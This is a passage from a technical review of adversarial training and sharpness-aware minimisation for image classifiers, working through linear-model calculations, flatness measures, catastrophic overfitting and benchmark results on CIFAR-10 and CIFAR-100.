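Adversarial training therefore shifts weight from the signal to the noise. The attack becomes less effective because the classifier relies less on the attacked coordinate. But the noise coordinates carry no information about new examples, so clean error rises, and in this model that rise outweighs the reduction in the attack's effect. Clarysse and colleagues prove that robust error increases steadily with the ε used in training, however strong the attack is at test time.

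For d = 1,000, n = 50, r = 12 and noise with standard deviation 1, g is about √(999/50) ≈ 4.5. The error rates below use this approximation.

| ε in training | Clean error | Robust error at ε = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.01% | 2.2% |
| 2 | below 0.01% | 9% |
| 4.5 | 2.2% | 31% |

Training against exactly the attack used at test time multiplies the robust error by 14. This result depends on the shape of the attack, because an ℓ2 attack smaller than the margin would leave the max-margin direction unchanged. Clarysse and colleagues show that small ℓ1 attacks cause the same harm, since the worst ℓ1 change falls entirely on the coordinate with the largest weight, which here is the signal coordinate.

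The harm disappears once the noise alone can no longer separate the training examples. For Gaussian noise, this happens at about two examples per noise coordinate, or roughly 2,000 examples when d is 1,000. Any weight on the noise then reduces the margin, so the max-margin classifier uses only the signal, with or without adversarial training. It has no robust error for any ε below r/2. When n is much smaller than d, ordinary training also fails to learn the signal, and the difference between the two methods narrows again.

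Clarysse and colleagues found a similar reversal in deep networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, where the attack placed a black 2 × 2 mask on each image. Adversarial training gave a higher robust error than ordinary training on small subsets and a lower one on larger subsets. The linear model explains the harm on small samples but not the benefit on large ones, because in that model ordinary training already produces a perfectly robust classifier when there is enough data.

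## Whether flat minima are robust to changed inputs

At a flat minimum, the loss barely rises when the weights change. For a linear classifier, flatness under the usual measures does not imply robustness to changed inputs, although flatness under a stricter measure does. A popular explanation for the robustness of networks trained with SAM relies on this implication, since it holds that SAM makes networks robust by finding flat minima.

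### Curvature in the weights and in the inputs

The loss on one example depends on both the weights w and the input x, so it has a curvature with respect to each. Let p be the probability that a logistic model assigns to the wrong label. The Hessian with respect to the weights is p(1 − p)xxᵀ, and its largest eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖x‖₂². The Hessian with respect to the input is p(1 − p)wwᵀ, and its largest eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖w‖₂².

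The sharpness of the logistic loss is its curvature in the weights, p(1 − p)‖x‖², where p is the predicted probability. Its curvature in the input, p(1 − p)‖w‖², is closer to what an attacker exploits. The shared factor p(1 − p) shrinks as the model becomes confident, but the two curvatures can still differ greatly. If w has length 10 and x has length 1, the loss curves 100 times as strongly in the input as in the weights.

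### How a changed input resembles a changed weight

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, begin with an informal argument like that of Zhang and colleagues, based on the symmetry between inputs and weights in a linear layer. If the layer has weight matrix W and an adversary changes its input x by δ, the output becomes Wx + Wδ. The layer would give the same output for the original input if its weights were W + V, with

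V = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖₂².

So if the loss stays low when the weights change by V, it also stays low when the input changes by δ.

The algebra is correct, but the argument assumes that V is small enough to stay inside the flat region, and V grows with W. In a linear classifier, matching the effect of the worst ℓ2 input change of size ε takes a weight change of length ε‖w‖₂/‖x‖₂. With ε = 0.5 and an input of length 1, that length is 0.5 when w has length 1 and 50 when w has length 100. The Hessian describes the loss only very close to w, and SAM checks it only within a fixed distance ρ, so neither may show how a weight change of length 50 affects the loss.

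Flatness implies some robustness to changed inputs if weight changes are measured relative to the size of w. Suppose each example may have its own weight change, of length up to ξ‖w‖₂. The worst change lowers the score by ξ‖w‖₂‖x‖₂, as does the worst ℓ2 attack of size ξ‖x‖₂ on the input. A classifier whose loss stays low under all such weight changes is therefore robust to these attacks. If all n examples must share one weight change, that change can still be the worst one for any single example, but averaging divides that example's loss by n, so the guarantee is much weaker.

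### Making any separating classifier flat

The Hessian of the average logistic loss is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ over the training examples. Suppose w separates the data, with every signed score at least m > 0, and no input is longer than R. Multiplying w by k raises every score to at least km. Since p(1 − p) is less than e^(−u) at score u, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is then less than

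R²e^(−km).

This tends to zero as k grows, whichever separating classifier w was. The decision boundary never moves, so the margin stays the same in every norm. (The loss has no finite minimum on separable data, so these are flat regions and not minima in the strict sense.)

The two points used earlier, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, show that flatness can be misleading. The direction (1, 0) has the largest possible ℓ∞ margin, 0.5, while (−1, 3) also separates the points but has an ℓ∞ margin of only 0.0625.

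| Weights | ℓ∞ margin | Lowest score | Largest eigenvalue of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 0.5 | 5 | 0.0026 |
| (40, 0) | 0.5 | 20 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| (−4, 12) | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.035 |
| (−40, 120) | 0.0625 | 10 | 0.000007 |

The classifier in the last row is about 370 times flatter than the one in the first row, but an adversary can fool it with a change to the input one-eighth as large.

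Multiplying the curvature by ‖w‖₂², a common correction for the scale of the weights, does not help here because ‖w‖₂² grows like k² while the curvature shrinks exponentially. With the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues) as the measure of curvature, the corrected value is 0.27 for (10, 0) and 0.11 for (−40, 120), so the fragile classifier still looks flatter. The relative neighbourhood described above avoids the problem because it covers changes large enough to reach the decision boundary when the margin is small.

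### Confidently wrong and still flat

The same effect appears in deep networks. Walter and colleagues split a network into its last layer, with weights W, and everything before it, which turns the input into a list of features φ. They measure relative sharpness, ‖W‖² times the trace of the Hessian for the last layer. For one example this equals

‖W‖² ‖φ‖₂² Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j. The sum is small whenever the network is nearly certain of one class, right or wrong.

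To vary sharpness without retraining, Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50 and tracked the loss along the path of a weak PGD attack on CIFAR-10 images. Larger factors made the network flatter and greatly reduced the rise in loss for most images. With a factor of 50, the loss on one image stayed almost constant for most of the attack and then rose sharply. They call the region before this jump a basin. Images with lower sharpness at the start tended to have wider basins.

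Multiplying all the class scores by the same positive number does not change which is highest, so, leaving aside any constant terms, the rescaled networks misclassify exactly the same attacked images. Rescaling only concentrates the rise in loss near the decision boundary, as multiplying w by k does in a linear classifier. The result above is therefore not evidence that flattening a network makes it more robust.

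They also found that during a stronger ℓ∞ attack, with ε = 8/255, sharpness rose at first, peaked near the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. The linear formula shows a similar pattern. p(1 − p) is 0.0066 at scores of both 5 and −5, although the loss is 0.007 at 5 and 5.007 at −5. An adversarial example can lie in a very flat region because the network is confident about the wrong label.

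### A robustness guarantee with a missing term

Walter and colleagues also derived an upper bound on how much an attack can raise the loss. For attacks of size δ, the bound has a δ² term proportional to relative sharpness, plus a δ³ term. They used this bound to calculate a radius within which a flat network should be safe. Opazo (2026) showed in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that this guarantee is false.

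The derivation omits the term proportional to δ on the grounds that the network is at a minimum. But at a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of the individual examples sum to zero and can each be nonzero. Opazo's counterexample has three training examples, all with the input 1, two labelled as class 1 and one as class 0. The best classifier gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, so every example has a nonzero gradient. Changing the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss for class 1 by 0.00232, more than 210 times the supposed maximum of 0.000011.

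The omitted term also matters in trained networks. Opazo changed the last-layer features of 2,048 test images in each of five CIFAR-10 networks. When the change was 0.1% of the features' length, the omitted term was typically about ten times as large as the sharpness term, and the loss rose by more than the sharpness term in every case.

The corrected limit on the rise in loss, for a change of length r to the features, is

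r‖g‖₂ + D²r²/8,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. For a linear classifier with two classes, D is ‖w‖₂ and ‖g‖₂ is p‖w‖₂. This limit is valid but very cautious when w is long. If the loss may rise by at most τ, the guaranteed radius for a confident example is about √(8τ)/‖w‖₂, which shrinks towards zero as w grows even though the margin stays the same. Flatness made the fragile classifier look safe, and the corrected guarantee makes the robust one look vulnerable.

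Opazo found a second defect in the formula for relative sharpness. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes all the class scores equally, so the predicted probabilities stay the same, but ‖W‖² can grow without limit. Subtracting the average weight vector from each class's weights before computing ‖W‖² removes this ambiguity, but relative sharpness still depends on confidence.

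### Does adversarial training sharpen the weights?

The reverse question is what training against input changes does to flatness in the weights. Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, argue that stronger ℓ2 attacks make the adversarial loss sharper. In their calculation the attack changes with w, so the Hessian for one example has two parts:

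p(1 − p)x′x′ᵀ + (pε/‖w‖₂)(I − ŵŵᵀ).

Here x′ is the attacked input, p is the probability of the wrong label after the attack, ŵ is w divided by its length, and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the ordinary logistic Hessian at the attacked input. The second term adds curvature in every direction perpendicular to w, because the worst ℓ2 change points along w and turns when w turns.

The theorem assumes that the gradient is zero for each example separately. The first part of the curvature is then zero, p is 1/2, and the rest is ε/(2‖w‖₂), which increases with ε. Yamada and colleagues compare classifiers with weight vectors of equal length and conclude that a stronger attack gives a sharper landscape.

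This assumption requires yx = εŵ, so ε must equal the length of every input, and the attack must move every input exactly to the origin. On a given data set, ε can take only one value, so we can't use the theorem to compare a weak attack with a strong one. If ε is below the ℓ2 margin, as is usual in the theory of separable data, the adversarial loss tends to zero, and so do both parts of the Hessian.

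A weaker version of the claim holds for well-fitted examples. For the input (1, 0) with label +1, weights (10, 0) and ε = 0.5, the largest eigenvalue is 0.000045 for the clean loss and 0.0017 for the adversarial loss, about 37 times as large, because the attack leaves the model less confident. Doubling the weights lowers the adversarial eigenvalue to 0.00001. So the adversarial loss can be sharper than the clean loss at a given stage of training and still eventually become arbitrarily flat.

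Yamada and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. The largest eigenvalues of the Hessian rose almost in proportion to the attack size ε, while random noise of the same size barely sharpened the loss landscape. The eigenvalues rose in the same way under ℓ∞ attacks, although the second part of the Hessian is absent there because ε‖w‖₁ has no curvature except where a weight is zero. At least for ℓ∞, the rise is therefore more likely to come from lower confidence under attack than from the attack changing direction as the weights change.

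One hypothesis is that a sharper landscape widens the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. The results on digits do not support this, because robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 0.3 was 95.4% on the training images and 96.6% on the test images. For a deep network on CIFAR-10, the gap widened from 5 points without an attack to 22 points at ε = 16/255. But the stronger attack also made the task harder, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of sharpness.

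### Sharpness that rises and then falls

Feng and Paudice found a different pattern in deep networks. In ordinary training with full-batch gradient descent, sharpness often rises to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stays near that value. Researchers call this the edge of stability. In a direction with curvature λ, one step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the distance grows whenever λ exceeds 2/η.

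Under adversarial training, sharpness also rose at first, but then oscillated and gradually declined to well below 2/η. Feng and Paudice saw this pattern in four kinds of network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. They also saw it with PGD instead of FGSM, and on photographs of house numbers. Small random changes to the inputs at every step did not produce the decline, so the decline isn't simply a result of training on inputs that keep changing.

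These experiments do not contradict the linear calculation, because almost everything about them is different.

| | Yamada and colleagues' theorem | Feng and Paudice's experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Model | linear classifier | deep networks |
| Loss | logistic | squared error |
| Attacked inputs in the Hessian | change with the weights | fixed |
| What is compared | different values of ε at an assumed optimum | successive steps of training, with and without attacks |

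Sharpness can fall under the logistic loss just because the weights grow and the model becomes more confident. Larger weights don't flatten the squared error in this way, because the network has to match a fixed target, so the decline in sharpness there needs another explanation.

Feng and Paudice study a toy model with two weights, a and b. The model predicts b(a + z) for an input z, and it has one training example, with input 0 and target 0. The loss is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Without an attack, the model fits the example whenever a or b is zero. From the starting points they consider, gradient descent ends with a = 0 and b still large, at a sharpness just below 2/η.

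An adversary who can move the input by ε can exploit any nonzero b, since b is the slope of the prediction with respect to the input. The worst error is |b|(|a| + ε), so only b = 0 gives zero loss. The sharpness there is (|a| + ε)², which could still be large, but gradient descent also reduces |a| to the order of √η. The final sharpness is therefore at most a constant times

η + ε².

With η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this expression is 0.02, while 2/η is 200, although the proof doesn't specify the constant. Robustness and flatness are linked in this model because the attack removes the slope that made the minimum sharp. But the resulting robust solution doesn't depend on the input at all, so it wouldn't be useful as a classifier.

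### Whether SAM's minima are flat

The popular explanation also assumes that SAM does find flat minima, and here the evidence depends on the measure. Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, studied which minima SAM can stay close to. For the squared error, and near a minimum that fits every training example, they derive the condition

λ ≤ (bΓ/(2ρη²))^(1/3),

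where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, b is the number of examples in each batch and Γ is a limit on the length of the gradient. Making ρ eight times as large halves the permitted sharpness. The derivation replaces the network with a linear approximation around the minimum and makes further approximations about the noise from random batches, so the formula is a better guide to trends than to exact values.

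Among 900 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a larger ρ went with a smaller top eigenvalue for every combination of network type, batch size and step size. The trend was statistically significant in 49 of the 50 cases. In one comparison, the eigenvalue was 291 with SGD and 167 with SAM.

When Deng and Pang pooled all the settings for each type of network, test accuracy was higher where their formula permits more sharpness, with a rank correlation of about 0.91. This is the opposite of what we would expect if flatter minima were always more accurate. Settings with a very large ρ or step size may explain this result, since too large a ρ lowers accuracy even as it continues to flatten the minimum. The main experiments did not test changed inputs.

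*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about SAM. It compares networks trained with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM, using three measures of sharpness, two of which correct for rescaling of the layers. The regularised networks often had sharper minima, yet they generalised better, were better calibrated and were more robust to perturbations.

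They argue that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. When they moved the classes closer together in artificial problems, networks still classified every test point correctly but ended in sharper minima. The linear formula predicts something similar, because for weights of a given length, a narrower margin means lower scores and a larger p(1 − p).

The two findings on SAM can both be right, because the top eigenvalue does not correct for the scale of the weights. Confidence may also explain part of the disagreement. Regularisation tends to stop a network from fitting its training set with extreme confidence, and relative sharpness is higher for a less confident network. If so, some of the extra sharpness that Mason-Williams and colleagues measured would reflect moderate confidence rather than fragility. However, they tested robustness with average-case perturbations,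 which a network can tolerate while remaining highly vulnerable to an adversary.

### Flatness of the adversarial loss

The flatness discussed so far has mostly been that of the loss on unaltered inputs. The flatness of the adversarial loss is a better candidate for predicting robustness, because that loss already includes the attack. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, studied it in connection with robust overfitting, a common problem in which the adversarial loss keeps falling on the training images but starts to rise on new ones. In their basic run on CIFAR-10, the overfitting began shortly after the first drop in step size, which came 40% of the way through training.

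Their measure changes the weights of each layer by up to a fixed fraction of that layer's norm, recomputes the attack for the changed weights, and records the rise in adversarial loss. One version averages over random weight changes, with fractions as large as 0.5. The other uses the worst weight change, and the loss rises quickly even at a fraction of 0.005. Both use the kind of relative neighbourhood that repairs the linear argument.

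Stutz and colleagues found no correlation across networks between robustness and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Rescaling one adversarially trained network changed this eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936 without affecting the network's robustness. By their own measures of flatness, flatter networks generally had a lower adversarial loss on test images, and the relationship was stronger when flatness was measured with random weight changes than with worst-case ones. Networks also became less flat as they began to overfit, so stopping training early gave a flatter solution.

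This is the best evidence linking some kind of flatness to robustness, but it is only a correlation. Early stopping, weight decay and additional unlabelled images could each improve robustness for other reasons and make the adversarial loss flatter as a side effect.

Adversarial weight perturbation tests the idea more directly by training for this flatness. Wu, Xia and Wang introduced it in 2020. It combines adversarial training with a step much like SAM's:

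1. Attack the inputs at the current weights.
2. Change the weights, within a fixed fraction of each layer's length, to raise the loss on the attacked inputs.
3. Compute the gradient at the changed weights and attacked inputs, and use it to update the original weights.

SAM itself uses unaltered inputs and a fixed distance ρ.

Perturbing the weights of a linear classifier as well as its inputs adds little protection that a slightly stronger input attack would not. If the attack has ℓ2 size ε and the weights may change by a fraction ξ of their length, the weight change lowers an example's score by at most ξ‖w‖₂(‖x‖₂ + ε), the same amount as raising ε by ξ(‖x‖₂ + ε). For an input of length 10, with ε = 0.5 and ξ = 0.005, this is equivalent to raising ε to about 0.55. Any larger benefit in a deep network has to come from its additional layers, where a change to one layer's weights also alters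 the inputs of the next.

Stutz and colleagues report that the method improves robustness on new images and reduces robust overfitting, but that early stopping is still necessary. Their plots of the loss around one network trained this way are puzzling, because the loss looks flat in random directions but particularly sharp in the adversarial directions that the method is meant to flatten.

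## What carries over to deep networks

For a linear classifier, a single gradient gives the worst change to an input and, in 1-SAM, the worst change to the weights. A deep network's gradient varies from point to point, so both methods train against an approximation of the worst case. Adversarial training with a poor approximation can produce a network with no robustness, whereas SAM improves accuracy even with a crude approximation.

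### When one step misses the worst input

FGSM relies on the loss continuing to rise in the direction where it first rises. Suppose that moving an image a fraction t of the way along the FGSM step changes its signed score to 3 − 16t(1 − t). The score is 3 at both ends, so the loss on the FGSM input is only 0.05. Halfway along, the score is −1 and the loss is 1.31. An adversary who takes steps a quarter as long reaches the halfway point after two steps and fools the network. A linear classifier can't have such a dip, because its score changes at a constant rate along the step.

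Deep networks can learn dips of this kind during FGSM training. Accuracy under PGD then suddenly falls to almost zero while the network still resists FGSM, a failure that Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. They compared several training attacks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested each network with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points.

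| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

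A random start made FGSM training work, but training failed again when the step was so long that every change to the input ended at a corner of the allowed box, as it does without a random start. Wong and colleagues suggested that the network had overfitted to a restricted set of changes.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tested this idea by forcing PGD's changes onto the corners as well. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety isn't essential. They argue that a random start helps because it shortens the average change, and FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. A random start followed by a step of 10/255 has about the same ℓ2 length as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. With early stopping, plain FGSM training with the 7/255 step gave 45.4% robust accuracy, compared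 with 45.6% with random starts.

Gradient alignment measures local linearity as the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within ε of it. For a linear classifier this is always 1. In one FGSM training run, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single epoch (one pass through the training set). Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. FGSM's single step no longer found harmful changes, so the network was in effect training on harmless ones.

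The collapse doesn't require much depth, since it also occurred in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies pixel-level noise, and setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Randomly initialised networks are much closer to linear around each image (alignment is 0.85 in a standard deep network), which helps explain why FGSM training works at first.

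After the collapse, the loss has much the same shape as in the example above. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained a network with FGSM at 8/255, then tested it with other step sizes. Its accuracy was unexpectedly high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network has learned to resist changes of particular sizes rather than all sizes up to ε.

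A warning sign can also appear before the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few training examples already have a lower loss after the attack than before it. This can't happen in a linear classifier, where an FGSM step always lowers the signed score unless every weight is zero.

### Why training does not correct itself

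Training on a strong attack again can reverse the collapse. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes runs that switched to PGD for a few batches whenever FGSM training began to fail. They collapsed several times but recovered robust accuracy each time, even without random starts.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, investigated why FGSM training doesn't recover from catastrophic overfitting unaided. Pan saved the weights and a running average of them every 100 batches. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robust accuracy. Pan concludes that the training loss does almost nothing to make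 gradient descent reverse the drift.

This is consistent with the FGSM loss staying low after the collapse, but 7.5% may be a larger change than it appears. Pan smooths the training labels heavily, so the correct class has a target probability of only 0.64. If the measured loss includes this smoothing, it can't fall below 1.44, while a network that guesses evenly among the ten classes has a loss of 2.30. Even a substantial improvement against FGSM would then look small as a percentage of the loss.

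The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout the event. Pan takes this as evidence that averaging cancels the drift, but a slow average that lags behind a steady drift could give the same result. With Pan's setting, the weights from the latest 100 batches make up less than 5% of the average. The paper also reports that in plain FGSM training the average eventually deteriorates too, so resetting to it fails there.

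Other recent explanations concern what the network learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. On this view, the trigger is the pattern that the training attack adds to an image. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. Both accounts are compatible with a loss of local linearity, which describes the failure but not the features the network uses.

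### Cheaper ways to stay robust

*Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that random starts delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's shorter runs, random starts raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. PGD with only two steps could also collapse at larger ε.

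Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which adds a penalty for low gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse even at ε = 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM.

SORA instead adjusts the size of the attack. Training already computes one gradient to build the attack and another at the attacked input to update the weights. Teymourian and colleagues compare the two, which takes almost no extra computation. In one run, the angle between the gradients began to widen about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD. SORA shortens its steps when the gradients no longer align, and draws the step for each pixel at random from the permitted range. For a linear classifier with the logistic loss, the attack makes the gradient larger without changing its direction, so SORA would soon allow its longest step.

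Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average when robust accuracy on a validation set drops by more than 8 points. It works with a training method that also keeps the network's outputs on clean and attacked images close together. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it enabled. Average accuracy under AutoAttack with the reset enabled was 50.45%. Three of these four runs never triggered a reset, so the evidence for it comes mainly from one run. In that run, raising the threshold to 10 points delayed the first reset by one epoch, and final accuracy was 7.9% instead of 50.6%.

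Such methods are hard to compare when each uses its own network and training schedule. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained more than twenty methods with the same network, data and number of epochs. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
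| FGSM from a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 minutes |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 minutes |
| LIET, a recent single-step method | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 minutes |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

FGSM scores above zero here because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, which comes before any collapse. Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but on CIFAR-10 these methods surpass only the version without weight averaging. The paper also says that every method used weight averaging, which seems to conflict with its separate results for PGD with and without it. LIET's practical result is still impressive, since it comes within half a point of the best PGD result in well under half the time.

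Measured robustness also depends on the test attack. One method in the benchmark averaged 47.2% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD but 32.5% under AutoAttack. In Pan's collapsing FGSM run, robust accuracy rose to 86% under a three-step attack, while a ten-step attack defeated the network.

### SAM's single step uphill

The gradient can also change direction along SAM's uphill step. For example, the loss a²/2 + 5b² in two weights, a and b, has gradient (1, 1) at the point (1, 0.1), which is at 45° to the a axis. One step uphill of length 1 reaches about (1.71, 0.81), where the gradient is at 78°. The highest loss within distance 1 of the starting point lies in the direction at 84°. The second gradient, which SAM uses for its update, is therefore much closer to the worst direction than the first, though still not exact.

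In *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Chen and Zhou (2026) propose that this is why SAM works. They prove that, for a loss with positive curvature in every direction, the loss at a large enough distance is higher along the second gradient than along the first. Their plots of a deep network's loss show the same pattern, but also show that the second gradient is often inaccurate. Taking more uphill steps can make it less accurate, because SAM computes the final gradient far from the original weights and then applies it at those weights. This may explain why Andriushchenko and Flammarion found no benefit from ten-step SAM.

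XSAM, a variant of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), tests several directions between the uphill displacement and the final gradient, and moves away from the one with the highest loss. The best mixture of the two changes slowly, so XSAM only needs to search occasionally. Training one network on CIFAR-100 took 2.43 hours with XSAM and 2.40 hours with SAM. In a linear classifier with a single example, the search would be pointless because both directions are multiples of the same input.

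*Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that curvature has little influence on SAM until late in training. SAM's approximate loss contains both the penalty on the gradient's length described earlier and a curvature term proportional to ρ². The first penalty dominates for most of training because the gradient is large, and curvature becomes important only when the gradient is small. Wang and colleagues therefore choose ρ at each step to keep the gradient term constant, which makes ρ inversely proportional to the gradient's length. The remaining penalty then depends mainly on curvature.

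Increasing ρ as the gradient shrinks would matter in a linear classifier too. On separable data, SAM with a fixed ρ has no effect on the final direction of w because it shifts each score by a bounded amount. If ρ increases, the shift can grow without limit, and that argument no longer applies. In practice, Wang and colleagues cap ρ and reduce the perturbation to zero at the end of training.

Neither explanation is complete. In *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay*, Han, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026) replaced SAM's weight change with a random one of the same length. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, this gave a validation accuracy of 76.5%, compared with 76.7% for SGD and 80.5% for SAM. At that length, SAM's improvement therefore depends on the direction of the change. Penalties on two standard measures of curvature also performed much worse than SAM, although Han and colleagues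 applied them only to the last layer.

Much larger random changes did help. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.075 to every weight raised validation accuracy to 80.1%, though training accuracy fell to 95.7%, compared with almost 100% for SAM. In a network with about 11 million weights, this noise has a length of about 250, but its component along any one direction is typically about 0.075, close to the usual ρ of 0.05. The length exceeds the component by a factor of about √d, and the effects of random and worst-case input changes on a linear classifier differ by the same factor.

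A crude uphill step does less harm in SAM than in adversarial training because researchers evaluate the two methods differently. They test an adversarially trained network with stronger attacks, which can find harmful input changes that the training attack missed. They usually judge SAM by accuracy on new images, without searching for harmful weight changes that training missed.

### SAM and adversarial training on the same images

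Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods directly. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 limit of 32/255. For adversarial training, ε is the limit used in training.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.4% | 43.6% | 77.7% | 19.6% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
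| Adversarial, ℓ2, ε = 16/255 | not reported | not reported | 74.3% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2, ε = 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

SAM improved robust accuracy without reducing clean accuracy on both data sets and on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs. The size of the gain depends on the baseline. In their opening comparison on CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues give a robust accuracy of 3.4% for standard training with Adam, another common optimiser. Replacing Adam with SGD closes more than a third of the gap to SAM.

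They conclude that SAM can replace adversarial training when clean accuracy matters more, but their results with a small ε weaken this case. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training with ε = 16/255, half the size of the test attack, lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points relative to SGD and raised robust accuracy by 46.5 points. SAM raised clean accuracy by 2.2 points and robust accuracy by 14 points. Someone who can't accept any loss of clean accuracy might still choose SAM, but adversarial training can improve robustness with a much smaller loss than the 12 points at ε = 128/255.

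The test attack is also very small. A CIFAR image contains 3,072 numbers, so an ℓ2 change of 32/255 spread evenly over them alters each by about 0.6/255, less than one brightness level. The usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows changes up to about 14 times as large in ℓ2 norm.

Zhang and colleagues did not test SAM at 8/255, but the feature measurements of Crawford and colleagues suggest that it would keep little of its robustness there, because the average change they needed in SAM networks was only about 3.3/255. Crawford and colleagues also found that SAM removes blind spots, which gives some independent support to Zhang and colleagues' results at small ε.

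The gain varies with the network. With ρ = 0.1, SAM raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11.9 points in the main network, but only 2.4 points in a wider one and 2.9 points in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. In semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, SAM's gains under attack were also mostly a few points or less.

The paper gives two different accuracies under AutoAttack for SAM with ρ = 0.3 on CIFAR-10, 47.8% in one table and 57.8% in another. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because accuracy under PGD, a weaker attack, was 53.5% with the same perturbation limit.

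Robustness to an adversary did not extend to ordinary image corruption such as fog and snow. Plain SAM scored 32.6% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, below SGD's 34.9%, although two variants of SAM scored about 36%. Adversarial training did worse, at 15.7% with ℓ∞ changes and 23.1% with ℓ2 changes. These scores are all surprisingly low for a middle level of corruption, so the comparison needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

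SAM needs much less compute than PGD training, with two gradient computations per update against eleven for ten-step PGD. But FGSM training also needs only two, so SAM saves little compute over a single-step method that avoids collapse. For very small ε, even plain FGSM often works, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion found no collapse on CIFAR-10 for ε up to 6/255.

### The state of adversarial training on images

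The strongest published networks are far more robust than those in the controlled benchmark. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. The best on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 had 75.3% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy. The controlled benchmark's best PGD result, 50.5%, came from a much smaller network trained without additional data, so most of the 25-point difference probably reflects scale and data as well as better training.

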